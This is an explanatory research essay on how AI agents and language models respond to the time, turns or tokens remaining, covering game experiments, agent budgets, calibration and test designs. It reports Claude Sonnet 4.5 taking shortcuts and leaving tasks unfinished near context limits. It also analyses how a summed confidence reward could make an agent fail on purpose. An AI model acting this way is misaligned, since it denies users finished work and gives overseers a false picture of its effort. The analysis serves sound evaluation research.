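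The two Claude models account for this difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5% of the time in the one-round version and 100% in the version with no chance of continuing, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 25% to 62.5%. The other four models averaged about 9% in both versions. In the longest matches, those four cooperated slightly less under random stopping, at about 14% compared with 18%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future may prompt cooperation even when no further rounds are possible.

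The models' average cooperation also hardly changed when the chance of another round (δ) rose from 50% to 75%. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this experiment only if δ is at least 54%, given payoffs of 65 each for mutual cooperation, 35 each for mutual defection, and 100 for a player who defects alone while the other gets 10.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and varied only the chance that a match would end after each round, which the prompt stated. Models played round-robin tournaments against standard strategies and one another. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable under grim trigger if the chance of ending is at most 50%.

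| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed on the side of the threshold where it should in theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to. The mix of opponents changed during a tournament because successful strategies gained copies in each new phase, but this can't explain Gemini's collapse. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, about three-quarters of all moves are first moves, which a model makes before seeing its opponent do anything. Even if all of Gemini's cooperative choices had been first moves, it would have cooperated on only about 3% of its first moves.

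Matches also stopped at round 30 if they got that far, as about 4.7% did when the chance of ending was 10%. In theory, players who knew about this limit should have defected throughout, because round 30 would be a known last round. Payne and Alloui-Cros list the chance of ending among the prompt's contents, but not the limit.

Each tournament ran once, and the results concern the stopping rule rather than k. They compare policies for different expected horizons, as did the results for the corridor agents without a clock.

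*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) covers the remaining case, a fixed length that the players don't know. Every match lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt showed only the current round number and didn't say when the match would end. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15. The paper's first version treated this as a departure from backward induction. The second version corrected the claim, because backward induction starts from the last round and so requires players to know which round that is.

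### A theorem about play without an end

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) models an agent that keeps probabilities for several strategies its opponent might be using. At each step, the agent samples one strategy according to those probabilities and chooses the best plan against it. Kang proves that when all players do this in an infinitely repeated game, their play eventually gets and stays close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

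The proof assumes that each agent's list of possible strategies includes the one its opponent is using, and that experience eventually rules out any alternative that would call for a different plan. It covers a broad class of games but doesn't apply to matches with a known last round. The theorem puts no limit on how many rounds play takes to settle, so a ten-round match could end first. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, and in an endless prisoner's dilemma both steady cooperation and steady defection can be equilibria.

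Agents that predict only the opponent's next move and reply to it converge to an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Akata and colleagues' "social chain of thought" prompt has a model predict and reply this way.

Kang used Qwen 3.5-27B to compare this prompt with a plan-ahead procedure and with direct answers. Matches had 200 guaranteed rounds, then a 75% chance of continuing after each round. The prompt described a cooperative plan and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it. In rounds 190 to 200 of the prisoner's dilemma, the planning procedure kept to the plan 99.5% of the time, and the other two never did. Cooperation here therefore required looking ahead, which destroys cooperation in a game with a known last round. Kang describes matched games of fixed length as the cleanest way to isolate the effect of future rounds, but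 the main text reports results only for random stopping.

### Calculation, imitation or habit

A model that defects in the last of ten rounds may have calculated from the stated length that no one can punish it afterward. It may also be imitating the many textbooks and papers in its training data in which players defect at the end of a prisoner's dilemma. Or it may have learned to defect at a particular round because its training matches were all the same length. The table lists what we would expect to see under each explanation.

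| Change to the experiment | Calculation | Imitation | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a different last round, with the same moves so far | Defection moves to the new last round | Defection probably moves too | Defection may stay at the usual round |
| Hide the last round but show the round number | No sudden change | Probably no sudden change | Defection may still come at the usual round |
| Make cooperation the best last move, but keep the familiar wording | Cooperation in the last round | Defection in the last round | Defection in the last round |
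| Train copies of a model on matches of different lengths | Copies behave alike | Copies behave alike | Copies defect at different rounds |

Affonso's cooperation matches can't distinguish between the three explanations, because the stated last round was always the tenth. The Gemini models' written reasoning mentioned "trust" and "reputation" through round 9 and switched to "strategic" and "defect" in round 10, but a model imitating a textbook could write the same words.

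The hidden 15-round matches are some evidence against a habit tied to the round number. If the models had learned to defect at round 10, the displayed number should have triggered defection. But the reported figures are averages over blocks of rounds, so they could hide a dip in a single round. A habit could also be tied to the words "last round" rather than to a number. Zheng and colleagues and *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compare games of known length with open-ended ones. Such experiments can show whether the stated ending matters, but not whether a model calculates from it or imitates what it has read.

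Changing the payoffs would help show whether a model is calculating or following a rule of thumb. The one-round matches suggest that the Claude models weren't simply calculating, since the same incentives in different words produced very different choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash's collapse is consistent with both calculation and a rule of thumb that short matches call for defection. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rose from 5 to 9, the chance of continuing required for cooperation would rise from 50% to 75%. A model told that the chance is 60% should then switch from cooperation to defection if it is calculating, but not if it is following a rule of thumb about short matches.

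The language-model experiments described here all tested models that were already trained, so they cannot show whether training on a fixed number of rounds creates a habit. A suitable experiment would train separate copies of one model on matches of 5, 10 or 20 rounds, then give every copy the same position and the same stated final round.

Training of this kind could also make cooperation unravel gradually, as it does among experienced human players. Suppose copies of a model play one another, can see the round number, and have learned to defect at k = 0. A copy that also defects at k = 1 earns 5 + 1 over the last two rounds instead of 3 + 1, so training reinforces defection at k = 1, and later at k = 2. The trained model would defect from early in the match even if it had never reasoned backward from the end.

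## Language-model agents with limited turns, tokens or minutes

The prompts in most of the repeated games included the number of rounds to expect. Language-model agents that write software or search the web also work under limits, but they may have to infer them. The table lists four common limits.

| Limit | What runs out | How the model may know what remains |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Room for the text the model can use at once, including its own output | A running count, or the length of the transcript |
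| Turn cap | Rounds of acting and seeing the result | A number in the prompt, or the record of earlier turns |
| Token budget | The total amount of text for the whole task | A stated total, or a countdown |
| Clock time | Minutes | A clock, or timestamps on files and tool results |

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set a cap of 160 turns for fixing software bugs and 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle. A run that exceeds its cap counts as a failure.

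An agent with a limit on turns, tokens or minutes should change its behavior near the end. Suppose a coding agent has written a fix that has a 60% chance of being correct. Testing and repairing it would take three turns and raise the chance to 90%, and submitting it takes one more turn. The agent should test first if it has at least four turns left, including the current one. Otherwise it should submit immediately, because an unsubmitted fix gets no credit.

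An agent that has thirty turns left but acts as though it had three accepts a 60% chance of success when it could have had 90%.

### Countdowns in the prompt

Some developers give their models an exact count of the tokens they have left. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of its Claude documentation, describes this feature in Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's servers add the size of the context window to the start of every request. After each tool call, they add the number of tokens used and the number remaining, such as 35,000 of 200,000 used and 165,000 remaining.

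Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, don't receive these messages. Developers can instead set a token budget for an entire task, covering the model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. The model sees a running countdown. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the countdown as advisory and as a way to help the model "prioritize work and finish gracefully". Developers who use this feature want the model's behavior to depend on the number of tokens left.

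### Wrapping up early

The best-known case of an unwanted response to a limit is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that as the context window filled, the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, summarized its progress and became quicker to settle on fixes and close tasks. It sometimes took shortcuts or left work unfinished even when it had plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", a term other developers have adopted.

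Instructions at the start of the conversation weren't enough to stop the behavior, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. A simpler remedy was to enable a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens but cap its use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally.

This remedy is informative because it changed the apparent limit without changing the real one. After using 150,000 tokens, the model can use 50,000 more in either setup, but a countdown based on the larger window would show 850,000 remaining. If the transcript is otherwise the same, a difference in behavior is horizon dependence in the strict sense. But Cognition gives no success rates for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

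Cognition also observed that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, yet gave very precise figures. This is puzzling if the model was receiving an exact count, but Cognition doesn't say whether it was.

An agent can wrap up early without having a biased estimate. In the coding example, testing first succeeds 90% of the time if enough turns remain and never if they don't, while submitting immediately succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that is unsure how many turns remain should therefore test first only if the chance of having enough is above two-thirds. Penalizing runs that hit the limit can also teach an agent to leave a margin before it, which hurts performance if the agent keeps the same margin when the limit is far away.

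Anthropic saw the same behavior in its long-running coding agents. It first tried *compaction*, which summarizes the earlier conversation so that the same agent can continue with a shorter history. This wasn't enough with Sonnet 4.5, so the engineers had to clear the context and start a new agent with notes from the previous one. Compaction frees space in the context window, so its failure suggests that the model was responding to more than the space left. For instance, a summary of many hours of work might indicate that the task should be nearly over.

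Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone when Anthropic ran the same system with Claude Opus 4.5, and that the resets had become "dead weight". So the surrounding software can't have been the whole cause. But the two models differ in many ways, and Opus 4.5 isn't on Anthropic's current list of models that receive a token count. The change could have come from different training, the lack of a countdown, or both. None of these accounts gives the limits under which the models were trained.

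### Predicting running time in minutes

An agent that has to work for two hours, or finish within thirty minutes, needs a rough estimate of how long its work takes. In 2026, researchers tested such estimates from two command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The tasks came from ProgramBench, which asks an agent to recreate a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Each agent had to predict, in the first line of its output, how many minutes the task would take.

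| Agent | Mean prediction | Mean running time | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72 minutes | 17.5 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 99 minutes | 85 minutes | 0.24 |

The slope measures how much predictions rise with actual durations when both are on logarithmic scales. It would be 1 for an agent whose predictions doubled whenever the running time doubled, and 0 for an agent that always gave the same prediction. With these slopes, when the running time doubled, GPT-5.5's predictions rose by only about 14% and Opus 4.8's by about 18%. Opus 4.8 seems accurate on average because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess. On runs shorter than 25 minutes, it overestimated by about as much as GPT-5.5 did on the same tasks.

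When the researchers tested newer models, they asked for predictions in separate sessions, because announcing a duration might affect how long an agent then works. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, tended to stop after about thirty minutes, almost regardless of the task's complexity. Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and scored 96.8%, compared with Sol's 82.0%. Giving the models the documentation or letting them examine the program first didn't improve their predictions, and Sol's predicted times became longer.

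A model trained under a fixed time limit might stop after a constant time, but other causes could produce the same pattern. A penalty for using many tokens would discourage long runs, and so could instructions in the *harness*, the software that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, so the harness affects how much work this model does. They didn't vary how any model was trained, so their results can't show that a training limit caused the thirty-minute pattern.

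The overestimates occurred across different kinds of tasks. The researchers assembled 235 tasks from 18 existing test suites and removed the original time limits. Among runs that scored at least 95%, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of 3.1 and Sol by a factor of 9.9. The overestimates were largest on short tasks. Both models estimated that a human expert would take three to four times as long as they would, which is evidence against the explanation that they simply repeated how long people take.

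Agents were much better at judging time already spent. After a task, the researchers copied the finished session and asked the copy how long the work had taken. Copies with a clock were almost always right, and ordinary copies were off by only a few percent. Giving the model just the transcript made its estimates significantly worse, and removing every timestamp and mention of time then doubled the errors. The sessions contained many clues about time, such as file dates and test results that included running times.

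The agents could also estimate the running time from the length of the transcript. The two had a correlation of 0.91, so length alone accounts for about 83% of the variation in running time in a linear fit. When the researchers controlled for length, the agents' estimates still had a correlation of about 0.4 with the true time, which suggests that the agents also used other information. If every training run ended at the same limit, transcript length would also indicate roughly how much time remained, much like the clues available to reinforcement-learning agents without a clock.

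### Predicting how many tokens are still needed

Lin and colleagues found the opposite bias when they asked about resources other than minutes. They recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run up to every turn before the last. At each stopping point, the same model had to either estimate a range for how much more it would use or declare the task impossible. This design separates the resources used to make estimates from those used to do the task.

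The four test environments were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), a search task, software repair, and a simulated warehouse in which the agent had to manage money, storage and time. In all twenty combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the resources they would still use more often than they overestimated them. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic.

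Both conclusions could be correct, even though the researchers who measured minutes described *BAGEN*'s as the opposite of theirs. An agent might expect to use 20,000 more tokens but actually use 30,000, which take just over eight minutes to generate at 60 tokens a second. If it had predicted thirty minutes, it would have underestimated the tokens by a third and overestimated the time by a factor of 3.6. An agent could make both errors if it thought it generated text much more slowly than it does. The two experiments also used different tasks, and in one the agents made predictions about the whole task at the start, while in the other they predicted what remained at each turn.

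The models in *BAGEN* were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Their answers changed sharply only in the last 20% of the budget.

Some of this delay would be correct. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of finishing on each turn and a budget of twenty turns. If it hasn't finished yet, its chance of finishing in time is about 56% with five turns left and 48% with four. If it can answer only "feasible" or "impossible", its most accurate answer changes to "impossible" when four turns, or 20% of the budget, remain. Looking only at failed runs makes even this perfect forecaster seem too optimistic, because nobody could have known earlier which runs would fail.

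The warnings were nevertheless useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if the harness stopped each run the first time the model declared the task impossible. Depending on the model, this would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Many correct warnings must therefore have come well before the runs ended.

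Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged feasibility correctly in 25.5% of Sokoban cases, and its ranges contained the true remaining resource use 10.5% of the time. Training on example answers raised the first figure to about 90%, and further training by reinforcement learning brought the second to 47%. When Lin and colleagues trained small models on either Sokoban or the search task and tested them on the other, the models earned only 17% to 36% as much reward as on the original task. This suggests that much of what they learned was specific to one task, possibly including how long its runs usually lasted.

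These experiments trained models to estimate budgets, not to act under different ones. The recorded runs also had no budget constraint while in progress. Estimates in these replays change with both new evidence about the task and the amount already spent, so they don't isolate the effect of the steps remaining.

### Confidence at each step

An agent can also report its chance of success at every step, so that the harness can stop it or ask a person for help when success looks unlikely. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (October 2026) trained agents to do this and examined what their confidence was based on. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Each run lasted up to 30 steps, and at each step the agent chose an action and rated its chance of eventual success from 0 to 100.

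The analysis uses AUROC, which is the probability that the agent was more confident at a random step from a successful run than at a random step from a failed run, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Before training, the agent's confidence scored 0.740 over all steps. A rule that ranked earlier steps above later ones, with no input from the agent, scored 0.817.

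A small example shows why the rule does so well. Suppose one run succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 30. There are 300 ways to pair a step from each run. The successful run's step comes earlier in 245 of those pairs, and the two steps have the same number in 10. Counting each tie as half, the rule scores 250/300, or 0.833, without any information about what happened in either run. If we compare only the first three steps of each run, it scores 0.5.

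In this setting, the step number helps predict whether an agent will succeed. An agent that hasn't succeeded by step 25 has probably run into difficulty, and it has only five steps left. Both are reasons for a forecaster to lower its confidence. But the step number can't help a controller choose between two attempts that have reached the same step. In the balancing task discussed earlier, long runs were a sign of success, so lowering confidence at later steps would have ranked the steps in the wrong order.

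An agent can also seem to foresee whether an attempt will succeed when it only knows how hard the task is. Suppose it makes equal numbers of attempts at an easy task, on which it succeeds 80% of the time, and a hard one, on which it succeeds 20% of the time. If it always predicts an 80% chance of success on the easy task and 20% on the hard one, its AUROC is 0.80, even though its predictions don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones within either task.

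Hathidara separated these influences by collecting several attempts at each task. One comparison used only the first three steps, where the step number is useless. Another compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. A third compared attempts at the same step of the same task.

| AUROC of the agent's confidence on ALFWorld | Before training | After training (four versions) |
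|---|---|---|
| First step, all tasks | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| First three steps, all tasks | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| First three steps, within the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| All steps, within the same task and at the same step | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Training improved the scores that include differences between tasks. The other two scores hardly changed, and none of the four versions met the target Hathidara set in advance for comparisons within a task. The agent learned to recognize from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it did not clearly improve at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one. The comparisons within a task used only 15 to 20 tasks for each version, and each version was trained only once, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

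Results were more encouraging in a second text environment, TextWorld, where the score for comparisons within a task rose by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three steps. But training also taught the agent to report its confidence in the required format more often, and Hathidara couldn't separate that effect from better judgment.

The agent's average confidence on ALFWorld also moved much closer to its success rate, and the expected calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare. About 20% of runs succeeded, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because failed runs were longer. An agent that reported 5.7% at every step would have almost no calibration error but could not distinguish between steps.

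### How the confidence reward shapes the answer

The training reward was based on the Brier score, but all four versions added a bonus. In one of them, the bonus favored confidence near 50% to keep the agent from always answering 0 or 100. If c is the stated confidence and p the true chance of success, this version's expected reward is highest where

−(c − p)² + 0.4c(1 − c)

is highest, ignoring terms that don't depend on c. The best report is c = (p + 0.2)/1.4. For a true chance of 5.7% this is about 18%, close to the 16% that the trained agent reported on average. The combined reward is therefore improper, and at least some of the remaining overconfidence may be what training asked for. The bonus is the same at every step, so it gives the agent no reason to respond to the time remaining.

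Adding up confidence scores over a run could give an agent a reason to fail deliberately. Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can influence the outcome it predicts, and certain failure is easy to predict. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of success until the last step, when the outcome becomes known. It earns 1 for succeeding, plus 1 minus the Brier loss for each confidence report. Each honest report of 20% has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. If the agent deliberately fails and reports 0% each time, it has no Brier loss.

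On the last step, trying earns 0.2 + 0.84 = 1.04 on average and giving up earns 1, so the agent would do best to keep trying. With one more step to come, trying earns 0.2 + 2 × 0.84 = 1.88 on average and giving up earns 2. The agent would therefore do best to give up whenever at least two reports remain, including the present one. The same incentive led forecasters to make later events more predictable.

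Hathidara's online training avoids this problem because it credits each step with the success of the run and that step's own confidence score, but not with the scores of later steps. Under the assumptions above, trying is then always worth p² more than giving up. The measured success rates were 20.1% before training and between 18.9% and 20.3% after, which is consistent with this.

### Training under different turn limits

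None of the experiments described here compared agents that differed only in the turn or token limit used in training. Hathidara used a limit of 30 steps throughout online training, and Lin and colleagues varied the task and the model. Two calculations show what such a comparison might reveal.

The coding agent in the earlier example writes a fix that has a 60% chance of being correct. If every training run ends three turns after the agent writes the fix, testing first always fails, so the agent learns to submit immediately. If every run allows ten more turns, it learns to test first. If neither agent can tell what its limit is, the one trained on short runs would submit an untested fix even with a hundred turns available, while the one trained on longer runs would start testing with only two turns left and fail.

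Only a comparison between the two would show the effect of the training limit, as with the corridor agents that had no clock. A model that stops after thirty minutes on every task could have learned that habit from a training limit, but the evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't distinguish this from the other explanations.

A training limit could also affect the confidence an agent reports. Hathidara's prompt included a log of the agent's earlier actions but didn't mention the 30-step limit, so the length of the log was a clue to the time remaining. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of completing its task on each step. After 25 unsuccessful steps, its chance of finishing within the limit is about 14% if the limit is 30 steps and about 90% if it is 100. An agent trained only with the 30-step limit could learn to report 14% whenever the log reached 25 actions, which would be well calibrated in training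 but far too low with a 100-step limit.

A second copy trained with a limit of 100 steps would learn to report 90% on the same log. If the prompt didn't mention a limit, the difference between the two copies would have to come from their training. If the prompt stated a limit, both copies should give the same answer, and any remaining difference would show how much each relied on the usual length of its training runs instead of the stated limit.

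## How to test a trained system for dependence on the time remaining

An experimenter can start with a single trained system and change only the number of steps remaining, which takes less compute than training several copies. The next step is to train matched systems on episodes of different lengths, such as 30 and 100 steps, and compare their confidence. This is the only way to show that the training horizon causes a difference. The experimenter can then alter the clock to find out which clue the system uses, and compare its answers with an exact solution in a small task.

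### Change only the steps remaining

We can give two fresh copies of the weather program the same readings for day 20, telling one that ten more forecasts will follow and the other that this is the last. Both should get inputs of the same length and be allowed the same computing time. Any consistent difference between their forecasts is either horizon dependence or an effect of the wording.

A third version that mentions an equally prominent but irrelevant number, such as the number of weather stations in the region, can help to separate the two. If this number changes the forecast just as much, the time remaining is probably not the cause.

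*Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar paired design to study how language models reason. It saves a partly finished piece of reasoning, adds a short cue, and samples several continuations. It then compares them with continuations from the same point without the cue, so differences in the earlier reasoning can't explain the result.

A language model can give different forecasts each time it answers the same prompt, so one pair of answers isn't enough. If repeated forecasts have standard deviation σ, the number of samples needed in each condition to detect a shift of δ is about

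n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size δ. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 63 samples per condition, or 64 after a small correction for estimating σ. Detecting a shift of 0.02 would take 394 samples per condition, and 0.01 would take 1,571.

These samples all come from one question, and the system may respond differently to others. If the true shift varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting an average shift of 0.05 would take about 26 questions, each sampled four times per condition.

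If the 64 samples show no difference, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.035 to 0.035. That rules out a shift of 0.05 on this question but not one of 0.02. Experimenters should also choose the main comparison in advance, such as k = 0 against k = 10, because running ten independent comparisons gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Train on different lengths

A shift in the first experiment doesn't show where the system learned it. A language model might have learned it from text about deadlines before anyone scored its forecasts. Finding no shift doesn't rule out an effect of the training horizon either. The corridor agents without a clock behaved the same way at every k, but those trained on short episodes learned different policies from those trained on long ones.

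To isolate the effect of the training horizon, we could train one group of systems on 5-step episodes and another on 20-step episodes. A third group would train on episodes that have a 5% chance of ending after each step, so they also last 20 steps on average. All three groups should start from the same model, see the same kinds of questions and make the same total number of forecasts. We would then test every system on episodes of every length.

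| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All groups give the same forecasts at every k | No effect large enough for the test to detect |
| All groups shift in the same way near the end | Something the groups share, such as earlier training or the prompt |
| Systems trained on fixed lengths shift near the end of any test episode, but randomly stopped ones don't | Fixed-length training taught them to respond to k |
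| Each fixed-length group shifts near step 5 or step 20, however long the test is | Training taught a habit tied to the steps elapsed |
| The groups differ by the same amount at every step | Training length changed the forecasts without making them depend on k |

About 36% of the randomly stopped episodes will run past step 20. The experimenter shouldn't cut them off there, because that would create a new deadline.

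The sample size for this comparison is the number of training runs, not the number of forecasts. A thousand forecasts from one short-trained system and a thousand from one long-trained system could differ just because the two runs began with different random numbers. If the average forecasts of identically trained systems have a standard deviation of 0.03, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about seven runs per group.

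*The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (Newman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that is a good model for this step. The researchers trained pairs of small networks to continue strings of nested brackets. Within each pair, the training data differed only in whether each string ended with a marker that the network had to predict. Every network closed brackets perfectly on strings of the lengths seen in training, so differences in basic skill couldn't explain the results on longer strings.

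On strings about ten times longer, the networks trained without the marker had median scores of 0.86 to 0.98 at closing brackets across five training runs, depending on how deeply the brackets could nest. Those trained with it had median scores of 0.60 to 0.68. Having to predict the end therefore changed how the networks handled the rest of the string. Removing the marker helped less consistently when Newman and colleagues trained networks to translate German into English.

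Their experiment varied whether networks had to predict an ending, not the length of training episodes. Maass and Janzen did vary the length in their career simulations, but they tested every agent only on the full career.

### Find out which clue the system uses

A stated count of the steps remaining, the step number and the length of the transcript all change together if every episode has the same length. Varying the episode length separates these clues. Step 8 of 10 and step 18 of 20 have the same number of steps remaining, while step 8 of 10 and step 8 of 20 have the same number elapsed. A system that responds only to the number of steps remaining should treat the first pair alike and may treat the second pair differently.

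The experimenter can then change one clue at a time:

- Hide it, for example by deleting the stated count.
- Shift it, by adding ten to every step number or padding the transcript with irrelevant text.
- Falsify it, by stating that ten steps remain when there are only two.

If the forecast follows the false count, the system is using the count. If the forecast doesn't change, the system may be relying on something else. Cognition used a false count in practice to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, by making the context window look larger than the usable space.

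Removing a single clue may have no effect because another gives the same information. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) encountered this when they trained language models to report how much of their reasoning they had completed, from 0 to 100%. The reports came at fairly regular intervals, so a model could estimate its progress from the earlier reports, regardless of the problem it was solving. The researchers therefore hid a random share of the earlier reports during training, rising to half. This usually made the models' estimates more accurate.

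### Compare the answers with an exact solution

Backward induction gives the correct answer at every k if the task is small enough. The task should include one question whose answer depends on k and one whose answer doesn't. A *bandit* task, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payout rates, can include both kinds of question.

Suppose machine A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.6. Nobody has tried machine B, and every payout rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. B's chance of paying on its first pull is therefore 0.5, but a win would raise the estimate for the next pull to 2/3. The table compares the expected winnings from trying each machine first and choosing optimally afterward.

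| Steps remaining after this pull (k) | Start with A | Start with B | Best choice | Forecast that B pays if tried now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | A | 50% |
| 1 | 1.200 | 1.133 | A | 50% |
| 2 | 1.800 | 1.783 | A | 50% |
| 3 | 2.400 | 2.433 | B | 50% |

The agent should try B if at least three pulls remain, because it then has enough time to benefit from finding a good machine, and otherwise stay with A. This choice is a *positive control*, where the experiment should find an effect. The forecast is a *no-effect control*, because a proper score rewards the same 50% forecast however many pulls remain.

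If the agent's choices don't respond to k, it may not know how much time remains or may not have learned to plan, so a steady forecast is little evidence about whether scoring affects its predictions. If its forecast changes but its evidence doesn't, training did not reach the optimum or the experiment changed something besides k. The advantage of trying B is only 0.033 at k = 3, which is hard to learn from noisy rewards, so it is better to include longer episodes, where the advantage is larger.

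The coin game with minimax regret also has a known answer, but distinguishing its forecasts of 0.800 and 0.795 would take about 6,000 samples per condition, assuming the same random variation as before.

The standard comparison of this kind is *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), which tested a theory from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The theory concerns *meta-training*, in which a network with memory is trained on many short tasks drawn at random and learns to adapt within each one. According to the theory, a network fully optimized in this way will behave like an ideal Bayesian learner whose prior matches the distribution the tasks were drawn from.

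Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each of ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all with 20-step episodes. In one prediction task, the program drew a coin's bias at random, and the network forecast each toss under the log score without being told the bias. They compared the trained networks with the Bayesian solution over 500 episodes and found their behavior "virtually indistinguishable". The networks still followed the Bayesian solution when run for 30 steps.

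The prediction results fit the baseline theory well. The correct forecast doesn't depend on k, and networks trained with a fixed horizon learned that forecast. But all the networks trained on the same length, and they were tiny by current standards.

The bandit results are less useful as a positive control. The formula for the optimal choice ends at step 20, but Mikulik and colleagues replaced it with *Gittins indices*, which are easier to compute but give the optimal choice for an endless version of the task, here with a discount factor of 0.95. In that version, about 36% of the total discounted weight falls after step 20. In the example above, a player using these indices would try machine B even on the last pull, when A is clearly better. The comparison also used total reward, which might barely change if a few choices at the end were different. A new test should use the exact finite-horizon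 solution and compare choices at each k.

Later work on whether language models also update like Bayesian learners has had mixed results. *Martingale Score* cites one experiment in which models that started with a biased belief updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires after many coin flips, and another that rejected the hypothesis that their learning from examples in the prompt is Bayesian.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, tested five frontier models on a task similar to the bandit but more realistic. The models chose batches of chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. They explored options with uncertain results less than any of the statistical methods did, although they mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. Removing earlier results from the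 prompt restored exploration.

An agent that explores too little at every stage can look like it is responding to a deadline. Akke and colleagues compared the models with a Bayesian method that they describe as a diagnostic rather than an optimal policy, so the gap between the models and that method doesn't measure how well the models accounted for the number of batches left.

### Test a series of forecasts for predictable changes

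Sometimes the only data available are a system's past forecasts. If each series of forecasts is about one fixed event, an evaluator can use the martingale property to test the system without knowing the correct probabilities.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster's expected *movement* equals the expected fall in its *uncertainty*. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty at a forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%.

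In their example, the forecast is the probability that two coins both land heads. The uncertainty starts at 3/16 and ends at zero. If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, the forecast goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, and the squared changes add up to a movement of 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16, and the two sequences that start with tails give 1/16 each. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the drop in uncertainty.

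When the test was applied to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In large sports betting markets, movement and the fall in uncertainty were close to equal after rapid changes that looked like trading noise were removed.

This test detects forecasts that tend to return toward 50% well, but it can't detect a predictable move that starts from 50%. Augenblick and Rabin note that a forecaster who always moved from 50% to 75% would pass. A better test for horizon dependence is to average the change in forecast over the last few steps across many questions. A coherent forecaster's average change should be close to zero. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, detecting an average rise of 0.05 takes about 73 independent questions.

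The sample has to include questions that resolved early, because forecasts can fall predictably among those that remain open, as in the hazard example.

**Betting against the forecaster.** *The diachronic Bayesian* (Vovk, 2024) describes a similar test as a game. A player called Sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and buys and sells tickets that pay 1 if the event happens, using the forecasts as prices. Sceptic can sell a ticket when the forecast changes, before the outcome is known. Sceptic can never go into debt. A large final capital is evidence against the forecaster.

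Suppose a system gives 50% when three steps remain and either 70% or 30% at the last step. If it is coherent, the two changes are equally likely, but this one rises three times in four. Sceptic spends all the capital on tickets at 0.50 and sells them at the last step, which multiplies the capital by 1.4 after a rise and 0.6 after a fall. After 24 questions with 18 rises and 6 falls, the capital is

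1.4¹⁸ × 0.6⁶ ≈ 20

If the forecaster is coherent, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The experimenter can therefore check the capital after every question and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Doing the same with an ordinary significance test would increase its false-alarm rate.

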